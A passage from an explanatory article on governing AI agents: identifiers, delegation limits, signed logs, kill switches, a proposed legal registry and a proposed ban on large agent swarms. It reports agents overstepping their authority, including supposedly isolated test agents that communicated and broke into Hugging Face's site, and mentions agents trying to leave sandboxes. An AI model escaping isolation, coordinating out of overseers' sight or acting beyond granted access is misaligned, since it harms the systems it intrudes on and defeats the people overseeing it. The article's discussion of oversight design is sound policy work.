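The shop's agent first has to know whose agent is writing. Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identifier for each running agent, linked to a person or organisation that answers for it. Without that link, somebody can register hundreds of agents and have them vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The cryptographic standards for such identities are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them the way Let's Encrypt issues the free certificates that let browsers verify a website. A narrower system already works for payments.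 Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

An identifier shows who owns the agent but not what the owner has allowed, so the personal agent would also carry a record of delegation. This record might let the agent claim up to €80 for this one order until Friday, but not accept store credit. Each hand-over should narrow the authority, so the shop's agent would give the bank's agent only the authority it needs to look up one payment. The receiving agent should also check the authority again before every important action, which would have stopped the server purchase. Withdrawing a permission early remains a problem because, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on a credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly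 reduce the risk, but an agent that works for weeks then needs constant renewals.

A shared log would let the parties reconstruct what happened. Each organisation would record its own agents' actions and cryptographically sign the record, and an investigator could use the common identifiers to join the records. In the refund example, the log would show the shop's "authorised" followed by the bank's payment, so the two companies could find the misunderstanding quickly. The shop's signature would prove that it vouched for its record, but not that the record is true. The log would also combine personal data that three organisations had held separately, so somebody would have to decide who may read it.

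Limits on authority can prevent the mistake, for example by requiring an employee to approve any refund above a certain amount. Before a payment, both agents can also restate the terms in a fixed form, including the amount, the account and whether the decision is final. This would probably have exposed the two meanings of "authorised", and it seems the easiest protection for a repeated transaction like a refund.

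The last group of proposals concerns stopping agents and reversing their actions. The bank could hold each refund for a day so that either side can object, though honest customers would also have to wait. When an owner shuts down an agent, the signal should also reach any subagents it has started, and agents should expire if nobody renews them. For failures that spread, Reid and colleagues suggest a model based on the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges. A marketplace operator can build these for its own platform, but nobody can yet build them across several platforms, because the operators have no forum in which to agree on a halt and it is unclear what legal protection they would have for the business they interrupt.

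### Standards in use and a proposed legal registry

Some technical standards are already in use. The Model Context Protocol, last revised in July 2026, sets out how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol sets out how agents communicate with each other. Some products manage agents' identities within a company. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September, runs each agent in an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

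Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that such tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an independent registry would tie every agent to a legal person. Each agent would carry contracts that software can evaluate at each action, together with the law then in force.

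In the refund example, the shop's agent would look up the personal agent in the registry to find the customer, then have software check the claim against the terms of sale and consumer law. Software can easily check that a refund doesn't exceed €80, but deciding whether the kettle was faulty or the customer dropped it takes judgement, and a model could get that wrong.

The two approaches differ mainly in how they would get people to take part. For open environments, Reid and colleagues rely on organisations adopting common standards voluntarily, and leave lawmakers to decide whether more is necessary. Blycha and colleagues want governments involved in the registry and organisations to admit only registered agents. That would cover more agents, but a shop that turned away unregistered ones would lose customers until most people had registered theirs. Blycha and colleagues' architecture is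 also still a design, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

### A ban on large swarms

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes a much simpler rule, outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, believes that people must stay involved to keep agents' behaviour in check, that they can do this with perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that no person or group could keep track of everything a larger number do. Davenport's main example is the OpenAI test of July 2026, in which supposedly isolated agents communicated and about 700 of the 1,200 went on to break into Hugging Face's site for sharing AI models. Davenport also rejects the idea that agents could monitor each other. Google DeepMind researchers are counting on such monitoring, although they admit that how to do it is an unsolved problem.

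A ban could work without registries or shared logs, which don't exist yet. But it would rule out uses whose results people can check without following the agents, such as the Navier–Stokes run, another of Davenport's examples. An exception for checkable work would have to require strong isolation as well as a check of the result, because a valid proof doesn't show what the agents did while producing it.

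A limit on the number of agents would miss much of the problem when the agents belong to different organisations. The refund involves only three agents, well below ten, yet nobody oversees all of it. If 1,000 customers each send one agent to the same shop on the same morning, the shop has to deal with a swarm that no single customer launched.
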